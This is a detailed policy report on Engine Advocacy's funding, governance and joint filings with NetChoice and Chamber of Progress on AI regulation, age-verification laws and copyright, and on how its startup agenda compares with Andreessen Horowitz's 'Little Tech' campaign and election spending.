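# Engine Advocacy's allies in AI policy: NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech" campaign

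## The four organisations and who pays for them

Engine is a US nonprofit that argues for the interests of technology startups in federal and state policy debates. It began in San Francisco in 2011, during the fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a copyright bill that many internet companies opposed, and now works from Washington with a handful of staff. It added artificial intelligence as a separate item to its policy agenda for 2024, after generative AI had caught lawmakers' attention the year before. It has joined two industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, in signing statements on AI policy, such as a 2024 letter against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Its arguments are also comparable to those of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigns for "Little Tech", its term for technology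 startups rather than large established companies. The four are different kinds of organisation with different funders, and a shared position on a bill does not by itself mean that any two of them are allies, share funding or take direction from one another.

A coalition letter is a letter to lawmakers or officials that several organisations sign, each committing only to that text. An amicus brief is a written argument that someone who is not a party to a lawsuit files with the court. A trade association represents the shared interests of the member companies that fund it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and laws usually identify such models by the computing power or money used to train them. An open model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can download and adapt. Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces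 state laws on the same subject.

### How Engine works and whom it answers to

Engine is two legal entities that share a name. Engine Advocacy is a 501(c)(4), the tax category for social welfare organisations. It may lobby freely, but its donors get no tax deduction. Engine's charitable arm is a 501(c)(3), whose donors do get the deduction but which may do only limited lobbying. According to Engine's *Legal* page, the charity carries out research, advice to startups and public awareness campaigns, while Engine Advocacy pays for meetings with members of Congress and work on particular bills. The present charity, Engine Foundation, dates from 2017. Cause IQ's *Engine Foundation* profile, part of a database of nonprofits, lists it as a subordinate of Engine Advocacy.

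Neither arm has dues-paying members. Engine's website describes a network of "thousands of startups", most of which cannot afford a lobbyist or a trade association, and says that conversations with them guide its policy work. On its 2022 tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, the foundation answered "no" when asked whether it had members and whether members or anyone else had the power to elect its directors. A founder who dislikes one of Engine's positions can complain or leave the network, but cannot vote out its leaders. That leaves the board and the donors as possible sources of control, and critics have focused on the donors.

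### The 2018 charge that Engine serves Google

In May 2018, the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability published the fullest attack on Engine, *The Lobbyist in the Garage*. It argued that Engine was "little more than a creation" of Google and pursued Google's interests in the name of startups.

The evidence included an invitation to Engine's 2011 launch party, which credited the project to Derek Slater, a Google policy manager, and asked guests to reply to another Google employee's work address. By the Campaign's count, two of Engine's three founders had worked at Google. The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google*, published the same day as the findings, says all three had, though the two accounts seem to differ over who the third founder was. The founders' startup incubator, Hattery, shared its office with Engine and paid Engine's political strategist until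 Google bought the incubator in 2013. The Campaign also counted at least seven former Google employees and consultants on Engine's board and advisory board.

Google had disclosed support for Engine every year since 2013 but never an amount. Engine's two arms together took in $4.4 million in contributions from all donors from 2013 to 2015, and Google's share of that is unknown. The total seems to leave out the $1.8 million that Engine Advocacy, the lobbying arm, passed to its own charity in those years. ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy* page, which draws on tax filings, shows $3.8 million in contributions to the lobbying arm alone, so counting the transferred money again as contributions to the charity would have brought the total to at least $5.6 million.

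The Campaign also matched Engine's positions with Google's on patent reform, visas for skilled immigrants, radio spectrum and SOPA. Its most telling example was SESTA, a bill against online sex trafficking that narrowed Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Google kept its opposition quiet. Engine's executive director at the time, Evan Engstrom, testified against the bill in Congress, and a Google lobbyist then cited his statements when writing to congressional staff.

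Engstrom told The Intercept that Engine based its decisions on the interests of startups in its network, "not the positions of our funders". Engine said Slater had helped get the group going but never had a formal role, and that Google had never directly paid a staff member's salary. Google called Engine independent. Engine named Apple, Facebook, T-Mobile, Sprint, Etsy, Bloomberg, the Koch Foundation and the Knight Foundation as other donors. Yelp, one of Google's loudest critics, had also given money, though its policy chief thought it had not done so for some time.

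Engine and Google both pointed to the Campaign's own funders. The Intercept reported that the Campaign received major funding from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court over the Android operating system. Oracle denied any part in the report and said it had not known that Engine existed. Funding from a rival is a good reason to ask which facts the Campaign left out, but it does not make the invitation, the job histories or the tax filings false.

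Engine's main evidence of its independence was its position on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. In 2014 Engine endorsed reclassifying broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which would bring providers under the stricter rules written for telephone companies. Google was more muted, and its trade group, the Internet Association, refused to endorse the step. Yet Campaign for Accountability listed net neutrality among the Google priorities that Engine had fought for. Both can be true if Google wanted net neutrality rules in general but hung back from the strongest legal route to them. In that case the episode is only weak evidence of independence, because Engine went further than its funder in a direction its funder did not much mind.

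### What this kind of evidence can establish

Grants, shared consultants and former employees show access and probably a common outlook, but they don't show who decided each group's positions. When Engine and Google oppose the same bill, Google's money may have shaped Engine's view, Google may have chosen to fund a group that already held that view, or the bill may have threatened both startups and Google. A list of matching positions can't separate these explanations, especially if an investigator compiled it by looking for matches. Google's share of Engine's budget would be more useful evidence, as would a position that changed when a grant arrived or ended.

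Engine's critics thought startups and Google wanted opposite things on competition policy. Both the Campaign and The Intercept remarked on how little Engine had to say about antitrust in 2018, when large companies were buying up small ones or copying their products. Engine has since taken up the subject. According to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), it published research that year on the benefits of acquisitions and filed comments with the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, warning against changes that would make mergers slower and more expensive. A large acquirer would want the same, and so would many founders, because selling the company is often how they and their investors get paid. On mergers, then, Google's interests don't conflict with those of founders who hope to sell, though a founder who hopes to displace Google might see it differently.

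### Engine's funders and finances since then

In its annual report for 2023, Engine named eight donors that had recently given $10,000 or more: Amazon, the Consumer Technology Association, Google, the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, Meta, Pinterest, Reddit and the Stand Together Foundation. Amazon, Google and Meta build large AI models themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz are not on the list. Secondary accounts from 2025 do count Andreessen Horowitz among Engine's donors, but they give no amount. If they are right, Engine has a direct financial link to the firm behind the Little Tech campaign, though outsiders cannot tell how much money is involved.

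The donor list doesn't show how much each donor gave, and the public copy of the foundation's 2022 tax return withholds donors' names. A few amounts are available from the donors' side. Cause IQ lists grants to the foundation of $120,000 from Kauffman, for work on the barriers that underrepresented founders face, and $10,000 from the Consumer Technology Association, both without years. The largest grant it lists, $485,556, came from Engine Advocacy. Much of the foundation's money has therefore passed through the lobbying arm, which makes its original source even harder to trace.

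The Stand Together money comes from a different part of the political spectrum. Stand Together is the philanthropic network associated with Charles Koch, and it includes the campaign group Americans for Prosperity. Its article *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*, from about 2021, reports that its grant-making arm, Stand Together Trust, had supported Engine's briefings for congressional staff since 2017. In 2020 the Trust extended its support to research, including a 2021 study which found that the average startup at the seed stage, its first round of outside investment, has about $55,000 a month for all its costs. Engine was still using that number in 2023 as a benchmark for what privacy laws cost small companies. The Trust therefore paid for evidence that Engine used in lobbying, which is ordinary practice in Washington and is little guide to whether the number is right.

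Engine is also small, and its revenue fell in 2024, the year of its latest filings. Engine Advocacy took in $812,360, nearly all of it contributions, down 41% from 2023, and spent $974,984, according to ProPublica. The foundation's revenue fell by a quarter to $461,755, according to Siviq. Engine Advocacy funds the foundation, so adding the two revenue figures may count some money twice, and their sum of about $1.27 million is the most Engine could have raised. Losing one or two large donors would hurt an organisation with a budget of that size, which gives such donors some leverage even if they never use it.

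Engine's board has fewer ties to Google than it used to, but some remain. Marvin Ammori, a longtime Google consultant, was last listed as a director in the 2019 filing. Josh Mendelsohn and Derek Parham, both former Google employees, were still among the five unpaid directors in 2024. So was Julie Samuels, a former head of Engine who is married to Mendelsohn.

### NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz

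NetChoice is the most straightforward of the four. It has existed since 2001 and, as a 501(c)(6), the tax category for business leagues, it openly serves its members' interests. In March 2026 it described itself to Connecticut legislators as "a trade association of leading online businesses" (NetChoice, 2026). Its *About Us* page credits the internet's success to "light-touch regulation" and lists many lawsuits against states. Its 2024 revenue was $22.6 million, about 28 times Engine Advocacy's.

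Meta and Google are among NetChoice's backers, according to a 2024 New York Times article, *The Tech Lobbying Group Helping to Broaden the First Amendment’s Reach*. Both companies were also on Engine's 2023 donor list. Engine and NetChoice therefore share funders, but that doesn't show that they have a joint budget or that either directs the other. The article doesn't establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz also funds NetChoice.

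Chamber of Progress is younger and places itself on the other side of the party divide. Adam Kovacevich, who had led Google's policy and external affairs team, launched it in March 2021 as an industry coalition for a progressive society. (Kovacevich also appears in the Campaign's 2018 report as one of the first people to follow Engine's Twitter account in 2011, which suggests little more than acquaintance.) The first partner companies, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Waymo and Zillow. They contributed money but got no board seats and no vote on policy. In August 2024, in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, Chamber of Progress called itself "center-left" and said that its corporate partners still had neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them. This differs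 from a conventional trade association, which its members usually govern, though a partner can still withdraw its funding.

The list of partners has changed since the launch. Press accounts from mid-2024 onwards also name Apple, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz as funders of the group. Andreessen Horowitz, whose campaign sets startups apart from large technology companies, was therefore helping to fund a coalition that several of those companies also funded.

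Andreessen Horowitz is a business that raises money from investors, buys stakes in startups and profits when those stakes gain value. It answers to its partners and to the investors in its funds. It has its own policy staff and takes positions under its own name. The firm's financial interest in its portfolio is plain, so there is no need to look for a hidden funder behind those positions.

The four organisations do not always publicly back the same proposals. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules, together with a wider framework for AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including separate entries for Andreessen Horowitz and NetChoice, but not Engine or Chamber of Progress. Engine is absent even though the list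 includes Meta, one of its donors, and Americans for Prosperity, a sister organisation of another donor. Engine may have objected to the plan, had no view, or never been invited to sign.

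## What Engine signs with NetChoice and Chamber of Progress

Between August 2024 and June 2026, Engine signed at least six documents with NetChoice, Chamber of Progress or the trade associations that usually join them. Chamber of Progress signed five of the six and NetChoice signed two. Only one of the six, a coalition letter against SB 1047, is about AI. The other five are amicus briefs about social media and app stores. Since that letter, Engine has mostly spoken about AI on its own.

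### The letter against SB 1047

Eight organisations sent the letter to Governor Gavin Newsom of California on August 28, 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the State Assembly. In the letter, which NetChoice (2024) published, they objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of AI models rather than their misuse. They also made a narrower complaint about the bill's threshold, which depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute". Large customers negotiate their own prices, so the signers thought developers would struggle to know which models the bill covered.

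The letter Engine signed makes a general case for California's technology industry. It never uses the word "startup" and doesn't include Engine's particular argument.

Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. It is hard to say how much difference the eight signatures made. Chamber of Progress noted in its announcement of the letter that members of California's congressional delegation and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had already come out against SB 1047.

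Nine days later, a separate letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), asked for the same veto. It had 14 signers, including the National Venture Capital Association, and did mention startups, which the signers said could lose the chance to build on the newest models. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both letters, but Engine, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress did not sign the second. Engine's absence doesn't mean that it disagreed with the request, and the same caution applies to other letters it didn't sign.

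### Briefs on social media and app stores

All three groups signed together again in October 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a lawsuit over the death of a child. A panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled that TikTok's algorithmic selection of videos for users is the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, and eight other groups asked the full court to rehear the case. CCIA's *Brief of Computer & Communications Industry Association, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress* (2024) argued that Section 230 protection depends on who created a post, and that choosing or ordering other people's posts doesn't make a website their author. The signers warned that search engines and review sites could also lose protection under the panel's reasoning.

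In that brief, Engine said its startups include companies that build "alternatives to larger, incumbent social media websites". NetChoice's backers include Meta, one of those incumbents. Small companies that host users' posts and the incumbents they hope to displace both rely on Section 230, so they can back the same brief even if they agree on little else.

In Utah and Mississippi, NetChoice was itself suing the state, and Engine and Chamber of Progress filed in its support.

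Utah's law requires social media services to check users' ages and sets privacy and content rules for minors' accounts. A district court blocked it in September 2024. Wikimedia Foundation (2025), the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, joined Engine, Chamber of Progress and the Organization for Transformative Works in asking the Tenth Circuit to keep it blocked. They argued that the law defines a social media service so vaguely that it could cover Wikipedia, or a volunteer-run fan fiction archive with a budget of less than $500,000 a year. They also gave the example of ListedB, a startup that connects beauty professionals with local clients. Engine probably supplied that example, because the brief cites Engine's own profile of the company. The appeal was apparently still open in October 2025.

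Mississippi's H.B. 1126 goes further by requiring websites to verify every user's age, obtain a parent's consent before a minor opens an account and try to keep minors away from broad categories of harmful content. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. A district court blocked the law in 2024. In April 2025, according to NetChoice's timeline of the case, the Fifth Circuit threw out that order and sent the case back. The district court then blocked the law again, and on July 17, as SCOTUSblog reported, the Fifth Circuit suspended the new order. NetChoice went to the Supreme Court four days later.

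Engine and Chamber of Progress joined a brief supporting NetChoice on July 28, together with CCIA, Internet Works, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and TechNet, a network of technology executives. TechNet (2025) and the other signers argued that Mississippi's law regulates speech according to its content, so it must meet the strictest constitutional test. They also called the law vague because services such as MyFitnessPal, GitHub and Bible.com would have to guess whether it covers them. They focused mainly on small companies, calling the cost of compliance "existential" for them and citing Engine's 2024 study of what age checks cost startups.

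The Supreme Court turned NetChoice down on August 14, allowing Mississippi to enforce the law while the case continued, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote that NetChoice had shown it was likely to win on the First Amendment question (quoted in Biometric Update, *NetChoice back in appeals court over injunction on Mississippi age assurance law*).

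The same six groups filed again on October 9, this time in the Fifth Circuit. TechNet (2025) and its co-signers added the argument that only well-resourced incumbents could afford to follow the patchwork of state laws. The appeal was still undecided on July 28, 2026. That day, NetChoice told the court that a recent ruling against a Texas child-safety law supported its case, according to MLex's *NetChoice says win against Texas law supports stay of Mississippi child-safety law* (2026).

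A footnote in the October brief bears on whether NetChoice controls its supporters. In it, the signers declared that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief, and that only the signers, their members and their lawyers had paid for it. If the declaration is accurate, NetChoice, which was a party, neither wrote nor funded the brief. Because the declaration allows for money from members, companies that support both NetChoice and one of the signers could still have helped pay for it.

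The July brief also describes its signers as "associations of companies" and warns of harm to their member companies. Engine has no member companies, so it seems to have accepted wording that suited the trade associations better.

In June 2026 the groups split between two briefs supporting the same side. The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for each app a minor downloads. Developers must give their apps age ratings, and a significant change to an app requires new parental consent. A district court had blocked the law, but the Fifth Circuit let it take effect during the appeal and thought Texas would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). CCIA and a student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, asked the Supreme Court to restore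 the block.

Engine filed with TechNet and SIIA. SIIA's *Brief for Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet, and Engine Advocacy* focuses on practical harm, especially compliance costs that companies could never recover if the law were later struck down. The three groups point out that the law also puts study tools and library apps behind a consent screen, and that parents who trust a seventeen-year-old can't give blanket consent. They add that app stores handle distribution that small developers couldn't manage themselves.

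NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed a brief with 14 other signers, many of them free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute. They argued that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to treat app stores as dealing only in commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely, because the same reasoning would turn much of the internet into commercial speech. The two briefs complement each other, so the groups may have divided the arguments between them. Engine may also have preferred to sign with two trade associations rather than a list of think tanks.

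| Date | Document | Signers besides Engine | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2024 | Letter on SB 1047 | Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, NetChoice, R Street Institute, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechFreedom | Veto the bill |
| October 8, 2024 | Brief in *Anderson v. TikTok* | CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association, Interactive Advertising Bureau, Internet Infrastructure Coalition, SIIA, TechNet | Rehear the case before the full court |
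| About June 2025 | Brief on Utah's social media law | Wikimedia Foundation, Organization for Transformative Works, Chamber of Progress | Keep the law blocked |
| July 28, 2025 | Supreme Court brief on Mississippi's law | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, Internet Works, SIIA | Restore the block on the law |
| October 9, 2025 | Fifth Circuit brief on Mississippi's law | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, Internet Works, SIIA | Find the law probably unconstitutional and restore the block |
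| June 2026 | Supreme Court brief on Texas's app store law | SIIA, TechNet | Restore the block on the law |

After Chamber of Progress, Engine's most regular co-signers are TechNet and SIIA, with four documents each, and CCIA, with three. The lawyers vary more than the signers do. King & Spalding handled both Mississippi briefs, but other firms represented the signers in the TikTok and Texas cases, and a Harvard law clinic represented them in Utah. That looks more like case-by-case cooperation than a standing legal team, though an alliance could also hire different lawyers for different cases.

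Engine doesn't join NetChoice in every case, either. In February 2025, Chamber of Progress, LGBT Tech and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation supported NetChoice's challenge to a California law, SB 976, without Engine (Chamber of Progress, 2025). Engine filed its own brief in December 2023 in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court case about state limits on how social media companies moderate content (Supreme Court, *No. 22-277*). Chamber of Progress filed with 11 other organisations, according to NetChoice's list of the briefs.

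### Federal preemption of state AI laws

On January 28, 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it wrote national rules. The 43 signatories included NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association, but not Engine, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, SIIA or Andreessen Horowitz.

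The letter argues that state AI laws hurt startups most, which is also Engine's position. In May 2025, while the House was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Engine wrote alone to the subcommittee about to hold a hearing on AI regulation. Its letter, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), warned that a patchwork of state AI rules would repeat the costs startups already faced under state privacy laws. Engine welcomed "recently advanced legislation" for recognising that AI rules should be national, presumably referring to the moratorium, but didn't name it or ask for it outright. More than 30 startup founders explicitly asked for the moratorium in another letter in the same hearing record. The Senate removed it from the bill that July.

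The Senate Commerce Committee's undated *List of Supporting Organizations* appears to come from the same fight, though it doesn't name the measure. It includes NetChoice, Google, Meta and "A16z and Marc Andreessen", but not Engine or Chamber of Progress.

Engine favours national rules but does not appear on some of the main lists of supporters. It may be missing from the January letter partly because of the letter's politics. Most of the signers are conservative or free-market groups, and the text praises President Trump's "steadfast commitment" to American leadership in AI. A group that works with both parties, or one like Chamber of Progress that calls itself center-left, might not want to sign that. The organisers may also never have asked them.

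It isn't clear whether Engine signed anything with NetChoice or Chamber of Progress on SB 53, California's 2025 successor to SB 1047, or on New York's RAISE Act. Both put duties on developers of frontier models, so a joint letter on either would be better evidence of cooperation on AI than another brief about age checks.

### Separate comments to the Federal Trade Commission

Engine and NetChoice can be compared more closely in the summer of 2026, when each commented on a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An executive order of December 2025 had required the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. In the draft, the FTC reasoned that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. That would breach Section 5 of the FTC Act, which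 bans unfair and deceptive practices, so complying with a state law might put a company in violation of the Act.

Engine said the draft treated state and federal duties as irreconcilable and would leave AI startups in "an untenable position". NetChoice (2026) similarly warned that a firm could face federal scrutiny for conduct its state requires, and that the FTC's guidance would give it no defence in state court. NetChoice wanted the FTC to protect companies that follow state law in good faith, publish a list of conflicting state laws and rule out retroactive enforcement. It thought the list would spare small developers the cost of becoming test cases.

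They also agreed that the draft would not deliver uniform national rules. Engine said the draft worked against that goal. NetChoice's reason was that the policy statement lacks the force of law and Section 5 contains no explicit preemption language. It noted that the Justice Department had avoided preemption arguments when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. NetChoice wanted the FTC to send Congress a report recommending preemption by statute.

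NetChoice and Engine may disagree about who should owe consumers an explanation. NetChoice wanted that duty to fall on the company that offers a product to the public, and gave the example of a startup with a customer service assistant, rather than on the laboratory that trained the underlying model. This would help model developers such as xAI, which NetChoice identifies as a member, but leave the duty with many of the startups that Engine speaks for. NetChoice also asked that no firm be liable for a business partner's choices outside its knowledge and control, which would soften the effect by protecting startups from liability for the laboratory's hidden decisions. Engine's summary of its comments doesn't address this question.

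NetChoice also raised concerns that go well beyond startups. It asked the FTC to exempt good-faith safety measures, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a cyberattack, from any finding of deception. It argued that the First Amendment protects companies' choices about how their models answer, and that "accuracy" makes no sense as a standard for fiction or contested moral questions.

### Copyright and antitrust

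On AI and copyright, Engine and the two industry groups mostly file separately. In April 2026, CCIA (2026), NetChoice and A.I. Progress filed a brief in a copyright case against Anthropic, arguing that fair use exists to promote progress rather than protectionism. That August, the same three groups filed CCIA's *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, A.I. Progress, Inc* (2026) in another case, supporting the AI developers' request for judgment without a trial. Chamber of Progress and EFF, a digital rights group, supported the same request in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026).

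Engine signed none of these. In autumn 2026 it filed its own brief in the copyright litigation involving OpenAI because it said the result would affect startups, even though the parties were some of the largest AI companies and rightsholders. It had also written alone to California legislators against AB 412, which would make AI developers identify and record the copyright holders whose works they train on. "Several pro-innovation and tech groups" did sign Engine's earlier copyright brief in *Cox v. Sony*, which argued that internet providers should not be liable for their customers' infringement. Engine's announcement doesn't name the groups, so NetChoice or Chamber of Progress may be among them.

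Engine, a startup group, didn't sign an antitrust letter that all of its most regular co-signers signed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published the *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) on June 11, 2026. The bill would stop the biggest platforms from favouring their own products, among other practices. The signers, who include NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, SIIA and CCIA, argued that it would hurt startups that depend on large platforms for payments, security and distribution.

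Engine does take positions on antitrust. In 2026 it wrote alone against AB 1776, which it called an unprecedented expansion of California's antitrust law. But the federal bill targets a few very large platforms, which some startups rely on and others compete with. Engine may have stayed out because its network is divided.

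## How Engine's "startups" compare with Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech"

Engine and Andreessen Horowitz both claim to argue for startups, and they give legislators much the same advice on AI. But they have somewhat different companies in mind, and their priorities differ outside AI.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) defined Little Tech as "tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents" and set no limit on a company's size, age or funding. The lack of a limit matters because Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in OpenAI, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, has named OpenAI alongside Microsoft, Meta and Google as a company that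 small developers struggle to compete with. The firm therefore has a financial interest in a company that may fall outside Little Tech.

Engine uses "startups" for small, new technology companies in every industry and state. Its *Startup Policy Agenda* (2025) states that "no one can credibly speak for all of 'Little Tech'" and distinguishes Engine from trade associations and from "an investor with portfolio companies". The agenda doesn't name Andreessen Horowitz, though the second description fits the firm. Before the firm's campaign began, Engine's *2022 Startup Agenda* (2022) had already made the point that the startup ecosystem "isn't a monolith". The warning about speaking for all startups applies to Engine too, since its staff choose which founders to quote.

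### The argument they share

Engine and Andreessen Horowitz both argue that complying with regulation has fixed costs, which burden the smallest companies most, and that each state that writes its own rules adds to those costs. They conclude that the law should target harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models, and that Congress should set the main national rules.

A fixed cost stays roughly the same however much a company sells. A lawyer needs about as long to read a statute for a company with five employees as for one with 50,000. Engine gives third-party audits and licensing as examples of AI rules that would impose high fixed costs. Other costs, such as answering users' requests for their data, rise with the number of users. Legislators can also choose duties that cost very little.

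In *The Precautionary Empire*, Collin McCune (2025), who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, compared the burden on small firms to the effect of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He noted that more than a thousand community banks had closed since then while the biggest banks grew. This is weak evidence, because the number of US banks had been falling since the 1980s and McCune doesn't separate the law's effect from that trend.

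Even if the burden is real, legislators can exempt small companies. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal AI law, would require transparency only from developers of frontier models. Perault addressed such limits in Andreessen Horowitz's 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. He said that people often reassure him that a rule "just applies to three or five companies", but that the firm wants many companies competing at the frontier.

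That reply shifts the argument from the startups that exist now to those that might one day train the largest models. Such a company would spend so much on computing power that a compliance team would be a small part of its budget, so the fixed-cost argument is weakest there. An exemption can still fail if legislators set the threshold badly or large developers pass their costs on to startups that use their models.

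Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, argued against a patchwork of state laws using the example of a messaging company that had to offer one product in Florida and another in California. A large platform could assign some of its many lawyers and engineers to the problem, while a startup might have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers away from its product. Engine makes the same argument using privacy law, on which 20 states had passed their own statutes by early 2025. It estimates that startups spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on privacy and compliance, and that each additional state law adds tens of thousands.

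The patchwork of state AI laws is easy to overstate. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year, but most bills never become law. States also copy one another's laws, and a company can sometimes follow the strictest version everywhere.

Others support federal rules but oppose displacing state ones. Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and opposes removing state protections until Congress offers much stronger ones. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against curbing state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. A federal minimum would leave some of the patchwork of state laws in place, so the two sides have to weigh startups' costs against the loss of state protections.

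Andreessen Horowitz's argument ends with the slogan "regulate use, do not regulate development". By that rule, prosecutors should treat fraud committed with an AI system as fraud, and a company whose AI tool discriminates in hiring should be liable under civil rights law. Engine similarly says regulation should be "outcome-focused", fill gaps in existing law and leave harmless uses alone. One objection is that penalties for misuse come after the harm, so they are poorly suited to harm that can't be undone.

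Andreessen Horowitz would let states keep regulating how companies use AI, including in consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model would therefore still face different rules in different states, while the model's developer would get one national set. On this point, the firm's plan offers more to companies that train models than to many of the startups Engine describes.

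### Engine's figure of $55,000 a month

Engine often supports the fixed-cost argument with its estimate that the average seed-stage startup has $55,000 a month, or $660,000 a year, to spend. If complying with one more state's privacy law cost $30,000, it would use up more than half of a month's budget.

The number comes from Engine's own 2021 study. Engine's *Research & Reports* says the group's research "informs our advocacy". The number measures what startups can spend, so it shows how much a given cost would hurt them, but not how much any law costs or whether a law applies to them at all. Many state privacy laws exempt companies that handle data on fewer than a set number of residents, often 100,000, so a young startup may be exempt.

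An average can also hide wide differences, and a few well-funded companies can pull it up. Engine's figure covers only startups that have already raised outside money, which Engine calls "relatively successful". Founders who live on savings and family loans probably have less, so the figure may be too high for much of Engine's network. Engine was still using it in 2025, after several years of inflation.

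### Grants, immigration and founders outside the main hubs

Engine estimates that only 1 percent of startups ever receive venture capital. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies from that 1 percent, while Engine also claims to represent the rest, and this explains much of the difference between their agendas.

For example, Engine wants Congress to renew Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer, two federal programmes that pay small companies to do early research without taking a share of the company. The programmes lapsed in September 2025 for the first time in their history. By January 2026 the National Institutes of Health had withdrawn its calls for proposals and could support only existing awards, according to Engine's *Startup News Digest 01/30/26* (2026). Engine also wants better access to bank loans and small-business programmes for women, rural founders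 and founders of colour.

Only one of the 11 companies that Engine featured in its 2025 agenda was in Silicon Valley. The others included a maker of material additives in Indianapolis and a telehealth company in the US Virgin Islands. Engine asks for rural broadband, affordable child care and a ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. Andreessen and Horowitz instead wrote about cryptocurrency, defence contracts, nuclear power and automated manufacturing, all industries where their firm invests or hopes to.

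The two mostly agree on immigration. Andreessen Horowitz wants more foreign graduates of American universities to stay and start companies. Engine asks more specifically for green cards for foreign graduates and a startup visa that leads to citizenship. They differ more in how they talk about the Trump administration. Engine (2026) condemned its "cruel and indiscriminate arrests and deportations", while McCune praised its AI Action Plan as a major step forward for builders. They were judging different policies, but Engine seems freer to criticise the administration.

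Engine also sometimes sides with investors. Its 2025 agenda supports favourable tax treatment of carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers. Engine argues that this encourages people to fund startups. The tax break also directly benefits venture capitalists, including those at Andreessen Horowitz.

### The firm's AI proposals and election spending

In late 2025, Andreessen Horowitz turned its general argument into a plan for Congress. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would apply existing law to harmful uses of AI, bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent, and give parents of teenagers more control. A federal office would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. A new national institute would offer startups and researchers computing power and data.

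The plan does place one duty on model developers. They would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and the terms of its licence. Less powerful models would be exempt. The requirement is light, since developers would not have to disclose test results or safety plans. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also favours a national framework, wants more, and in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* it urged Congress to adopt national transparency and disclosure duties for frontier developers.

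Engine's main AI positions don't include a plan as detailed as Andreessen Horowitz's, but Engine agrees with parts of that plan. In September 2024, for example, Engine backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to expand public AI resources. The bill resembles the firm's proposal, made a year later, for an institute.

Engine has nothing comparable to the firm's election spending. Andreessen and Horowitz pledged in 2024 to support politicians who back Little Tech and oppose those who don't, regardless of party. Much of their money for AI has gone to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Nearly all of that came from Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna,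 who gave $25 million between them. Brockman is president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies.

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given more than $115 million to federal politics by May 2026, including money for cryptocurrency causes, Latin Times reported, citing The New York Times. That made them the largest known donors of the election cycle. Engine Advocacy, which began 2024 with a staff of six, would take more than a century to spend as much at its 2024 rate.

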